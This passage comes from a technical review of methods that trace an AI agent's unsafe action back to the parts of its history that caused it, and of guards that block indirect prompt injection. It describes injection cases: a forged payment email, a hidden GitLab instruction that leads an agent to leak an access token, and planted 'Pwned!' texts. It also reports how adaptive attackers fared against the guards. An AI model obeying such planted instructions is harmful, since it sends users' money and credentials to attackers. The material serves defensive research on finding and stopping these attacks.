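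Whether a changed token matters depends on what runs next. Recorded code is unaffected by the difference, but a live agent would read the new text and might react to it. One run with 1,365 requests to the apps passed even the strictest check under both settings, although the agent had used the same login token throughout in one reconstruction and 20 different ones in the other. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried the first token again. The music app accepted the token in one reconstruction and rejected it in the other. The comparison of databases had missed this difference because the app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory.

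These figures come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent, so they do not give a general failure rate for replays. But they show that no single check can certify that a restored state is faithful enough for every continuation.

### A proposed standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's action to its history should run an experiment from a restored state and include a "replay certificate", a report of how well the restoration worked. To produce it, the overseer continues from the restored state with nothing changed, compares the result with a separately executed reference run, and reports how often the two agree. The overseer must fix the acceptable rate in advance. For a claim about one particular run, the two continuations should match exactly when they use the same random numbers, but for a claim about probabilities, outcomes need only occur about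 equally often in both.

They found no such measured rate in the earlier replay methods they examined, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay. Shah's tool can report how often replayed actions match, but the paper gives no figure. An overseer investigating afterwards also has only one live continuation to compare with, so they will often have to use a state rebuilt from the recorded steps as the reference.

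Their case against merely labelling finished runs comes from ActBench, a safety benchmark with 24,000 agent runs. Responses from online services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, more than any other route. This mostly reflected how the benchmark was built rather than a weakness to service responses, because its designers had put the malicious text there in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs.

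After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, meaning that the odds of an unsafe action were 15% higher when the text came from a service. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02. It includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data do not show that the route matters. (They do not show that it doesn't, either.)

The experiments they recommend change the history in one of four ways:

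| Change to the history | What the overseer does | Example from the payments run |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Corrects an error or substitutes a correct history | The email contains the genuine bank details |
| Change of source | Keeps the text identical but attributes it to someone else | The forged details appear in the user's own message |
| Length-matched placebo text | Substitutes harmless text of the same length | A newsletter replaces the forged email |
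| Injected error | Adds an error to a run that did not contain it | The forged email arrives in a run with a genuine one |

Repairing the email tests whether it was necessary for the transfer, and injecting it elsewhere tests whether it was sufficient. Changing the source separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of the agent's trust in its sender. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory changed the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The placebo text controls for the possibility that a long history alone alters the agent's behaviour. It differs from a placebo replay, which leaves the history unchanged.

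### A repaired history in a damaged world

Editing the history does not undo the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the payments assistant had saved the forged account in its list of payees before making the transfer. An overseer restores the state just before c8 and puts the genuine details into the email and the later reasoning, but the payee list still contains the forged account. The agent may select the vendor's name and pay the forger again, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the email made no difference.

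Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this experiment measures the direct effect of what the agent sees while the world stays as it is. It may also put the agent in a situation that no real run could produce. To measure the total effect, the overseer has to restart before the email arrived, or repair both the history and the payee list. Restarting earlier is usually safer because the overseer doesn't have to find every trace of the damage.

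Errors in an agent's earlier work can greatly reduce its success on later tasks. In ChainSWE, a coding benchmark, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

### What to record during a run

An operator cannot collect most of this information afterwards. Combining the requirements of Shah, Luan and colleagues and Chawla and Koul with the faults described above gives a fairly definite list:

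- every request to the model in full, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, and every response
- the exact model version and sampling settings
- every tool call with its arguments and result, and the order in which the calls happened
- snapshots of files, databases and program memory, all from the same moment, before each outside input that an overseer might later want to change
- the positions of random-number generators, the time on the clock, and the state of any login sessions

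Logging the calls takes little time or storage. Chawla and Koul's tool added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded interaction, so 300 interactions would take less than half a megabyte. However, they measured this on six tiny agents, and a long run will need much more space if the log stores the whole history again at every model call.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with replay. The recordings contain passwords and personal data, so Chawla and Koul's tool removes sensitive values before saving anything. If it removed the account number from the forged email, a later replay could not show the agent the email it originally saw. An operator who wants to investigate harmful actions therefore has to keep some sensitive data and restrict access to it.

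The log also records only the calls that developers have marked. During a replay, an unmarked call to a clock or an outside service runs live, and the tool's checks will not detect a change in the result.

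## What do scores based on removing or revealing parts of the history measure?

Replays are slow, and sometimes nobody can restore the earlier state. An overseer who has the text of the run can instead alter the recorded history and compute how probable the recorded action is after the altered text. This is faster because the model only assigns a probability to each token of the recorded action, without running tools or generating new text. Several scores work this way, and they can disagree completely about the same run.

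### Deleting one component

The leave-one-out score is the fall in the action's log-probability when one component disappears from the record:

LOO(c_i) = log π(a | H) − log π(a | H without c_i)

Here a is the target action and H is everything recorded before it. A negative score means the deletion makes the action more likely. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the score this way for passages in a prompt. Chen and colleagues apply it to agents and divide by the number of tokens in the action, which makes long and short actions comparable without changing the ranking within a run.

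*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. This also leaves the leave-one-out ranking unchanged, because every deletion starts from the same full history. For scores whose starting point varies, the choice can change which component ranks first.

### Revealing the run in order

Qian and colleagues reveal the components one at a time, in the order they occurred, and record how much each one adds:

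g(c_i) = log π(a | c_1, …, c_i) − log π(a | c_1, …, c_{i−1})

They argue that an agent's run, unlike a set of retrieved documents, has an order that an attribution method should take into account. They want to find the component that, when it first appeared, moved the model towards the action. The gains from each component add up to the total rise in the action's log-probability between the first component and the last, so no rise is counted twice.

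In one of the paper's test runs, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to send the user's Amazon address details to an outsider, and the assistant obeyed. The email body had the largest gain, which is the result an overseer would want.

### Two sources of the same false details

The payments run is harder because the forged account number reached the agent twice, in the email (c3) and in the vendor file (c6). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the assistant pays as soon as it has opened the file, without writing out the reasoning in c7, and the plan and calendar make no difference. Let the recorded transfer have a probability of 0.02 if the history contains neither forged source, 0.90 if it contains either one, and 0.92 if it contains both. (The 0.02 is generous for an account number the model has never seen. A smaller figure would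 raise the large scores below but leave the pattern the same.)

Together the two sources raise the log-probability by log(0.92 / 0.02) = 3.83. Leave-one-out gives each of them log(0.92 / 0.90) = 0.02, so both look harmless. The incremental score gives 3.81 to the email, because it came first, and 0.02 to the file. If the assistant had opened the file before the email arrived, the file would get 3.81 and the email 0.02.

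The Shapley value, as before, averages over the possible orders. Write v(R) for the log-probability of the action when the history contains only the components in the set R. With n components in all, the value of component i is

φ_i = Σ over sets R without i of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in R come before i. With two sources there are only two orders. The email adds 3.81 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.91. The file has the same value. Long histories have far too many sets to evaluate, so researchers estimate the average from a sample of random orders.

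Now suppose the assistant pays a new account only if the email and the file agree. The transfer has a probability of 0.92 when the history contains both forged sources and 0.02 otherwise. Deleting either source lowers the probability to 0.02, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 3.83, and the two scores add up to 7.66, twice the true total. The incremental score is 0 for the email and 3.83 for the file.

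| Score | Either source is enough: email, file | Both are needed: email, file |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02, 0.02 | 3.83, 3.83 |
| Source alone, compared with neither | 3.81, 3.81 | 0, 0 |
| Incremental | 3.81, 0.02 | 0, 3.83 |
| Shapley | 1.91, 1.91 | 1.91, 1.91 |
| Joint total | 3.83 | 3.83 |

The Shapley values always add up to the total, but they are the same in both cases, so the overseer cannot use them to tell whether blocking one forged source would have prevented the transfer. The second row of the table can help. It uses a method that Wang and colleagues call single text contribution, which keeps the instructions and shows the model one text at a time. If a source scores high alone and low under leave-one-out, something else in the history can have the same effect, while the reverse pattern means that the source needs something else in the history to have its effect.

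### How much credit should a duplicate get?

Researchers disagree about how to score sources that repeat each other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points whether one of them contributes or all three do. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero. The paper treats this as a failure of the method and argues that identical contributors should get equal credit, here 14/3 points each.

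Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view. Their score measures how much information a component provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. They worry that shared credit makes copied text look like independent agreement, and that an attacker could exploit this by repeating a malicious instruction. They give the example of a traveller who gets the same directions to a café from two people, and say the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none.

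Their formula doesn't do this, however. They prove that exact duplicates all score zero, including the first copy. That is reasonable for deciding which text to trim from a prompt, since either copy is dispensable. But it is bad for an overseer looking for the source of a fraud, because a forger could make both documents score zero by planting the same details in each.

One way to handle this problem is to delete repeatedly. Wang and colleagues do this when an attacker has planted more texts than their method returns in one pass. They remove the texts it found, check whether the output has changed, and search again if it hasn't. When a document contained ten copies of a malicious instruction and each pass removed five texts, the search stopped after 2.11 passes on average.

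### Fitting a line to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many components at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of zeros and ones that keeps each source with probability 1/2, and compute the probability f(v) of the original response given only the sources kept.
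3. Convert that probability to log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)), which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
4. After a number of such draws, fit the log-odds with a straight-line formula, b + w_1v_1 + … + w_dv_d. The weight w_i is the score of source i.

The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them become exactly zero. This suits the problem because a generated sentence usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

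A linear formula treats each source as adding the same amount regardless of what else is present, which is wrong for the two forged documents. If all four combinations occur equally often and we ignore the penalty, the email and the file each get a weight of 3.17 in log-odds. The fitted formula then predicts that deleting the email alone would cut the chance of the transfer from 0.98 to 0.68, but the actual drop is from 0.92 to 0.90. The weights are also 3.17 each when the transfer requires both documents.

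Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few deletions to test the formula, for instance by checking whether it ranks them correctly. That check would miss the fault in this example, because the formula correctly ranks "both" above "either one" above "neither", which gives a perfect rank correlation. An overseer should also compare the predicted probabilities with the actual ones.

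The fitted weights shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose any one of five identical documents is enough to cause the action. A copy matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one of 16 random deletions, so its fitted weight is a sixteenth of the joint effect. Its Shapley value is a fifth of the joint effect, and its leave-one-out score is zero. Leave-one-out also did poorly in practice when Wang and colleagues planted five malicious texts, as only 17% to 34% of the texts it selected were malicious.

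ContextCite can also correct an investigator's assumptions. The researchers had inserted a string into a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York State, to make a model refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence already in the article, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the inserted string.

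### Searching groups of text

TracLLM applies these scores to very long contexts. The user chooses K, the number of texts to return. The method divides the context into slightly more than K groups, scores each group as a unit, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every group contains one text. With 200 texts and K = 5, it begins with eight groups of 25, keeps five, splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13, and reaches single texts by the sixth round of scoring.

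Any of the scores above can rank the groups, but the choice of score matters when causes work together. Wang and colleagues give an example with two planted texts: one says that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", and the other tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither text has an effect alone, but Shapley values can still reveal them because some of the sampled orders add one group when the other is already there. In a test with such pairs, scoring each text alone recovered 14% of the planted texts, while the full method recovered 95%.

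The full method changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. This is meant to keep a text that completes a chain of reasoning in some orders from losing credit for the orders in which it came too early. In the payments example, measured in log units, the change raises each forged source's score from 1.91 to 3.81 when either source is enough, and to 3.83 when both are needed. Both sources are then easier to spot, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. The method also computes leave-one-out and single-text scores, and uses the highest of the three scores for each text.

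Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values and K at least as large as the set of responsible texts, the search finds every responsible text in two situations. In the first, the output appears if and only if at least one text from the set is present. In the second, it appears only when the whole set is present. Real cases can be more complicated, so the proof is useful mainly as a check that the search doesn't discard causes for no reason. For example, a transfer that required a remembered approval and either of two forged documents would fit neither situation. An agent that pays only 90% of the time wouldn't fit either, because the proof treats the output as certain or impossible.

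### From a component to a sentence

After finding a component with a large gain, Qian and colleagues look for the sentence responsible. They cut off the run at the end of that component, c_i, and compute two quantities for each sentence s in it:

Drop(s) = log π(a | c_1, …, c_i) − log π(a | c_1, …, c_i without s)

Hold(s) = log π(a | s) − log π(a | c_1, …, c_i)

Drop measures whether the action needs the sentence, and Hold measures whether the sentence is enough by itself. The final score is their sum. The first term of Drop cancels the last term of Hold, which leaves

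Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log π(a | s) − log π(a | c_1, …, c_i without s)

So the score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

Suppose the transfer has a probability of 0.90 after the forged email. The probability is 0.02 without the sentence that gives the account number, and 0.001 with only that sentence as the history, so the sentence scores log(0.001 / 0.02) = −3.00. Deleting the email's greeting leaves the probability at 0.90, and the greeting alone gives a probability of one in a million, so the greeting scores log(0.000001 / 0.90) = −13.71. Both scores are negative, but only their ranking matters, and the sentence with the account number ranks higher.

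Hold makes the method less vulnerable to repetition. If the email gives the account number in two sentences, deleting one might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, but the remaining sentence would still score −6.78, far above the greeting. Cutting off the run before the vendor file arrives also helps, because the file then can't make the email look unnecessary.

Hold, however, shows the model a single sentence with no user request and no description of the available tools. A sentence that contains an entire command will score well, but one that matters only in combination with the request, such as "the second supplier is cheaper", may not. The method also examines only the components that the incremental score has already selected, so a mistake in that selection carries over to the sentence-level results.

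### Histories that an agent would never see

All these scores depend on how the model responds to an edited text, and the edit itself can affect that response, apart from the information it removes or reveals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie removes the fact that he lives in New York, but it also makes "he" refer to John, which changes who visits San Francisco.

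Agent histories have more structure that a deletion can break. If an overseer deletes the calendar output (c5) from the payments run, the agent's request for the calendar remains but has no reply, so the most natural next step is to request it again. Suppose the probability of paying immediately falls from 0.92 to 0.40 for that reason. The calendar then has a leave-one-out score of 0.83, about forty times the score of the forged email, although the calendar's contents had no bearing on the payment.

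Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating a tool call and its output as a single component. This keeps the history well formed, but the score doesn't separate the effect of the agent's decision to make the call from the effect of the information that came back. An overseer who suspects the information would do better to keep the call and replace the output with an ordinary one. Random deletion is harder to fix because it removes about half of the components each time. In a run of 300 components, most of the edited histories will contain calls without outputs, outputs without calls, and conclusions about documents that were deleted.

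### Actions that look impossible too early

The incremental score doesn't leave gaps, since every history it uses is the real beginning of the run. But it computes the probability of the final action at points where no sensible agent would take it. Suppose the probability of the recorded transfer is one in a million after the system prompt alone, when the model has no reason to pay anybody, and 0.02 after the user asks the agent to pay the vendor. The user's request then scores log(0.02 / 0.000001) = 9.90 and the forged email scores 3.81, so the innocent request ranks first.

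The request raises the action's probability by 0.02, and the email raises it by 0.88. A log-probability score, however, gives a component a lot of credit for making an extremely improbable action merely unlikely, and early components do this just by establishing the task.

A run from Qian and colleagues fits this pattern. A user asked two questions about an attached memo, and the agent answered that a safe's combination was now 7-2-9-4 and that a meeting had moved to the Blue Lagoon Cafe. The user's questions received the highest score, although only the memo contained the answers. The memo also scored highly, and the agent needed both components to answer, so the result isn't wrong. But if the combination had been false, an overseer using these scores to find its source would have checked the user's questions first.

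### One wording of the action

The scores use the probability of the action exactly as the agent wrote it. Suppose the payments assistant's memory contains a note to write memo lines in capital letters, and the recorded transfer has the memo "MARCH INVOICE". Without the note, the agent would write "March invoice" and send the same money to the same forger. Removing the note might lower the probability of the recorded string from 0.60 to 0.01, which gives a leave-one-out score of 4.09 even though the note had no effect on the harm.

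Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can score a selected part of a response, given the words before it. An overseer could score only the account number to find which source supplied it, but that wouldn't explain why the agent decided to pay. Liu and colleagues compare the recorded action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question. The same transfer can therefore have one ranking for its account number and another for the policy that permitted it.

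Qian and colleagues suggest replacing the log-probability with a measure of similarity in meaning, or with a score from a model trained to judge actions, but leave both to future work. For models that don't reveal probabilities, Wang and colleagues generate a new output from the edited history and measure how many words and phrases it shares with the original. This measure still depends on wording, so two transfers that differ only in the account number would look nearly identical.

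### What counts as one component

The ranking also depends on how the overseer divides up the history. The email and the vendor file each have a leave-one-out score of 0.02, but combined into a single unit they score 3.83. Shapley values also depend on the division. Suppose any one mention of the account number is enough, and the overseer splits the email into two parts that each contain it. There are now three equivalent units instead of two, so the email's share of the credit rises from a half to two thirds, even though the agent read the same text.

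Dividing text by length can split one cause across two passages. Wang and colleagues cut documents into 100-word passages, and in some tests they deliberately split a malicious instruction, putting the command in one passage and the answer to output in the next, so neither made sense alone. Very small units cause a similar problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their linear formula predicted the effects of deletions less well when the units were single words, possibly because words depend on one another much more than sentences do.

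For a first search, whole messages and complete tool interactions are probably the safest units to remove or reveal. An overseer who suspects that some units repeat the same information can then merge them and score them together.

### What happens to the rest of the run

None of these scores estimates an observation's total effect, because none lets the agent respond to the change and continue acting.

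| Score | What the model sees | What happens to later components |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The whole history except one component | They stay as recorded |
| Incremental | The run up to one component | They are absent |
| Drop-and-hold | The run up to the chosen component without one sentence, then that sentence alone | They are absent |
| ContextCite | A random half of the history | Those that remain are as recorded |
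| Shapley, TracLLM | Many different subsets of the history | Those that remain are as recorded |

Leave-one-out holds the later steps fixed, so it measures a direct effect. In the full payments run, the forged email had a tiny direct effect but a large total effect, because the agent's reasoning in c7 already contained the account number. When the agent has already copied an observation's content into its own notes, a low score therefore doesn't rule out that the observation influenced the action.

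The same thing can happen within two sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement may appear to have no source in the context, because the model can work out his age from the first.

ContextCite and Shapley values sometimes remove the agent's reasoning along with other components, which may restore some of the email's credit. But deleting the reasoning is different from letting the agent write new reasoning after a genuine email, because the new reasoning might lead it to phone the vendor. The incremental score removes all the later steps and gives the probability that the agent would make the transfer immediately, so it excludes any payment the email could lead to several steps later.

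The gap should be smallest when the observation comes right before the action. Leave-one-out and the incremental score are then equal, since both compare the full history with the history minus its last component. Chen and colleagues found both scores more accurate in these cases than when other components came in between. But the score covers only the agent's next step. If the vendor file is the last thing the agent reads and the overseer deletes it from the history, the probability of paying immediately may drop sharply, but a live agent could open the file again and send the money one step later.

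## How often do those scores find the source of an unsafe action?

To measure a score's accuracy, researchers need runs in which they already know what caused the unsafe action. They can then report Hit@1, the share of cases in which the score ranks the known cause first. Such runs are scarce, so most tests rely on someone's interpretation of the run.

Qian and colleagues ran such a test on their eight runs. Five people marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have contributed to the agent's final action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. Drop-and-hold ranked a correct sentence first in 94% of cases, while leave-one-out and ContextCite each did so in 81%. The exact figures, 0.9375 and 0.8125, equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the gap is probably two components out of 16.

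This test skipped the hardest part of the search, which is choosing the components. The incremental score had already chosen them, so each method only had to pick a sentence inside them. A method could get full marks for finding the sentence that people considered most relevant in a component, even if that component was the wrong one.

Qian and colleagues describe the chosen components case by case, and an overseer might disagree with some of the choices. In one run, a user told a fitness agent about a knee injury from squats, and the agent later recommended gentle exercises. The highest-scoring component was the agent's reply to the user's message, not the message itself. In another run, a user reported a rainstorm, and the agent moved a delivery from the front door to the garage. The highest-scoring component was the step where the agent updated its memory. Both steps mattered, but in each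 run the information came from the user's message.

Four of the eight runs were entirely benign and only one involved an attack, so the 94% says little about unsafe actions.

### A benchmark of 1,351 runs

Chen and colleagues took their much larger set of runs from three sources. In AgentDojo, agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading data where an attacker has planted instructions. Agent3Sigma Stage consists of longer conversations, where an attack can develop over several turns. Agent3Sigma Canary gives agents real tools and files that persist. Together, the three sources supplied 532 unsafe actions, 409 ordinary task actions and 410 refusals.

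The labels give one primary cause per run. For some unsafe actions, they also list other components that contributed, in two groups. The attack chain contains the steps through which the attacker's influence spread, and the execution chain contains the steps that carried out the harm. In one example, a user builds up a pretext over several messages (the attack chain), then makes a request that leads the agent to stored credentials (the primary cause). The tool calls that follow form the execution chain.

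Chen and colleagues then computed the leave-one-out and incremental scores for nearly all the runs. The table gives Hit@1 for the primary cause.

| Action to explain | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 531 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| – cause immediately before the action | 189 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| – cause further back | 342 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary task actions | 409 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
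| Refusals | 409 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Leave-one-out finds the labelled cause of an unsafe action slightly more than half the time. Always blaming the component just before the action would find it 36% of the time, and the incremental score does no better than this simple rule. The rule would also have been right in more than half of leave-one-out's successes (about 161 of 287).

When the cause comes immediately before the action, both methods give it the same score, but they can rank it differently because they score the other components differently. The incremental score tends to favour early components, such as the user's request, so it can rank a planted instruction second.

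The same tendency probably explains why the ranking of the two methods reverses on ordinary tasks. If the agent is doing what the user asked, the request usually is the cause, so a score that favours the request will look accurate. Leave-one-out underrates the request because, by the time the agent completes a task, its earlier steps make the request easy to guess, and deleting it changes little. Both methods were always right in the 117 ordinary runs where the action directly followed the request and the only other candidate was the system prompt. In the other 292, leave-one-out found the cause 12% of the time and the incremental score 47%.

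For an overseer who is investigating harm and so knows that the action was unsafe, the evidence favouring leave-one-out comes from AgentDojo and Stage, where it scored 0.60 on each. On Canary, the set with real tools, it scored 0.33, compared with 0.37 for the incremental score. The difference is about five of the 114 runs, so neither method is clearly better there.

### Finding the rest of the attack

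Chen and colleagues also measured how many components of each chain appeared among a method's top three. The combined figures below weight each source by its number of runs:

| Chain | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack chain | 127 | 23% | 37% |
| Execution chain | 214 | 77% | 42% |

Leave-one-out is good at finding the steps that carried out the harm but poor at finding those that spread the attack, as one would expect from a score that measures only direct effects. In AgentDojo's unsafe runs, which average about nine components, three random picks would probably recover more of the attack chain than leave-one-out did.

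The earlier steps are often more useful to an overseer. Knowing that the agent opened a settings page before leaking a password helps explain how the leak happened, but doesn't show which message to block next time.

### How far to trust the labels

A language model drafted the labels. Chen and colleagues mention human review in their list of contributions, but the checking procedure they describe does not include it. A program checks that each labelled component exists and comes before the action, a language model checks whether the label makes sense, and a model repairs the labels that fail.

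Such a reviewer can make systematic mistakes. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari (2026) built 12,536 synthetic agent runs with a label on every step, and used a language model to screen them. In 1,500 of the runs, legitimate content resembled an attack. A manual check of 1,200 runs showed that the model had mistaken such content for attacks. A model that labels causes might likewise pick the most suspicious-looking text, whether or not it affected the agent.

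The AgentDojo labels are probably the most reliable, because the benchmark's designers planted the malicious instructions themselves. If an agent carries out the attacker's exact goal, it almost certainly got that goal from the planted instruction. Leave-one-out still missed the labelled cause in 40% of those cases, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of its errors.

Requiring one primary cause is also a problem when more than one observation could have caused the action. In the payments run, the forged email and the forged vendor file could each have caused the transfer, so if the label named the email, a method that ranked the file first would count as wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that a list of equal causes would make the labels less consistent, which is reasonable for a benchmark.

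The strongest check would be to replay each run with the labelled cause replaced and see whether the agent still takes the unsafe action. Chen and colleagues did not do this, although AgentDojo is a simulation that researchers can reset. Hit@1 therefore measures agreement with a model's reading of the transcript.

The runs are also short, averaging from about 7 components for ordinary AgentDojo tasks to 22 for unsafe actions in Stage. The longest run has 97. Accuracy already drops sharply once anything separates the cause from the action, so an overseer should expect worse results in a history of several hundred components.

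### Checking a tool call before it runs

Some researchers use attribution to stop harmful actions before they happen. Their guards intercept a tool call and check whether the user's request or some outside text caused it. These guards mainly target indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out whenever an agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or moving money. A small model computes a score for the user's request, Δ_U, and for each tool result, Δ_S. Both are divided by the number of tokens in the action. The guard triggers if any tool result satisfies

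Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

With the default setting, τ = 0, this means the action depends more on that tool result than on the user's request. A larger τ makes the guard stricter. When the guard triggers, another language model rewrites the flagged results to remove instructions while keeping the facts. The guard also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged result, and the agent then chooses its action again.

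When the reasoning was not blanked out, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. In one banking run, the agent had already accepted a fake notice that a payment would unlock a file, and it sent the money even after the guard had removed the notice.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step replay instead of a probability score. A language model rewrites everything the agent has read to keep the information but remove the commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. The agent then chooses its next step again from this rewritten history, with its own earlier actions unchanged. If the agent no longer calls the same tool, the guard blocks the original call. If it calls the tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

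Both groups tested their guards on AgentDojo. The table shows results with and without each guard against an attack disguised as a message from the user. Their task sets differ somewhat, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | CausalArmor | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 33.0% → 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% → 56.3% | 57.6% → 67.4% |
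| Ordinary tasks completed, another model | 92.8% → 86.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 59.8% → 54.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Running time under attack | 1.4 to 2.0 times as long | 2.8 to 2.9 times as long |

In runs without an attack, CausalArmor added 22% to 30% to the running time. AttriGuard's delay was about 21 seconds per task with Gemini and 27 with Llama. Neither guard has an obvious reason to make an agent better at ordinary tasks, so the gains on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that differences of a few points mean little. (AttriGuard also tells the agent to issue independent tool calls together, which may account for part of its gain.)

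### What the guards' success says about attribution

These low attack rates do not prove that leave-one-out finds the source reliably, because a guard can stop the attack even if it flags three harmless tool results along with the malicious one.

Kim and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result without attribution. It kept attack success at or below 0.63% in every test, about as low as CausalArmor. But it completed 8 to 15 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks and took roughly twice as long as an unguarded agent. So the cleaning provides most of the security, and attribution is mainly useful for deciding when to skip it.

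Long runs are difficult for AttriGuard because every legitimate tool call has to pass the test. If each legitimate call had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 17% in a run with 18 calls and 95% in a run with 300. With Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard lowered the completion rate on travel tasks, which required up to 18 tool calls, by about 20 percentage points. He et al. blame harmless differences between the original step and its replay. They suggest asking the user to confirm flagged calls instead of blocking them.

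A more basic problem is that outside text often influences an action legitimately. For example, an agent asked to send money to Alice may have to look up her account number. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases like this in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In each one, they kept the transfer identical but moved a necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. CausalArmor's score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it shifted more than when they changed the recipient to someone the user had not chosen.

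No threshold solved the problem, and one that never flagged a legitimate action in these cases missed most of the unauthorised ones. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the score from its published description because the code was not available, so the original may behave somewhat differently. A false alarm from CausalArmor also does limited damage, because it leads to a rewrite rather than a refusal.

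On the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the guard could distinguish between the two kinds. It still cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9% in live runs of 14 other tasks, where outside text conflicted with the user's request.

The payments run shows why this distinction matters. The user asked the agent to pay the vendor and left it to find the account number. The forged email supplied a false number but contained no instructions. CausalArmor's cleaning step keeps facts, so the forged number would probably survive it. AttriGuard's softened history would still contain the number, and the agent would propose the same transfer. He and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the user lets untrusted content decide a critical detail, because attribution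 cannot establish whether that content is genuine.

### Following a graph of the run

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, which looks for attacks whose individual steps all seem legitimate. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. A hidden instruction on the page leads the agent to open the settings, create an access token and send it to the attacker.

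The system turns the run into a graph that links two steps when data or trust passed from one to the other, or when one made the other possible. It then calculates whether the harmful outcome would have occurred if the injection had been blocked. A classifier uses these results to decide whether the run is an attack. If the graph is missing a link, the calculation can make a real cause look irrelevant. The abstract reports strong detection and few extra model calls, but gives no figures for attack success, lost utility or delay.

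*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to investigate an attack after it has happened. It works out from the agent's recorded reasoning which tool results led to which later calls, and marks the calls that go beyond the user's request. It then traces the marked calls back from the harmful action to the text that started them. In 94% of cases, it found where the malicious text entered, even though the researchers had mixed the attacks with 9,000 unrelated tool calls.

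The method starts by cutting the log at the user request closest to the harmful action, which removes most of the unrelated material and makes those extra calls less of a challenge than they seem. The same cut would remove the true source if the agent had read it while handling an earlier request. An overseer of a long-running agent would therefore miss an instruction that had been in the agent's memory since the previous week.

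### Attackers who know the guard

He and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of AttriGuard and let it see which calls the guard blocked. It was allowed 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.6%) and six with Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%), compared with 25% to 82% against the other defences in the test. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes with Gemini. In every successful case, the attacker's goal looked like a natural part of the user's task, such as visiting a website for more information.

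This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Four successes in 61 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 16%.

The evidence for CausalArmor is weaker on this point. Kim and colleagues tested it against a language model that could read the conversation and alter a shop's product database. The attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and running time rose by 38%. The attacker adapted to the conversation, but the paper does not describe it as knowing the guard's rule.

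Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a run of T steps:

T × m × e^−(β + γ)

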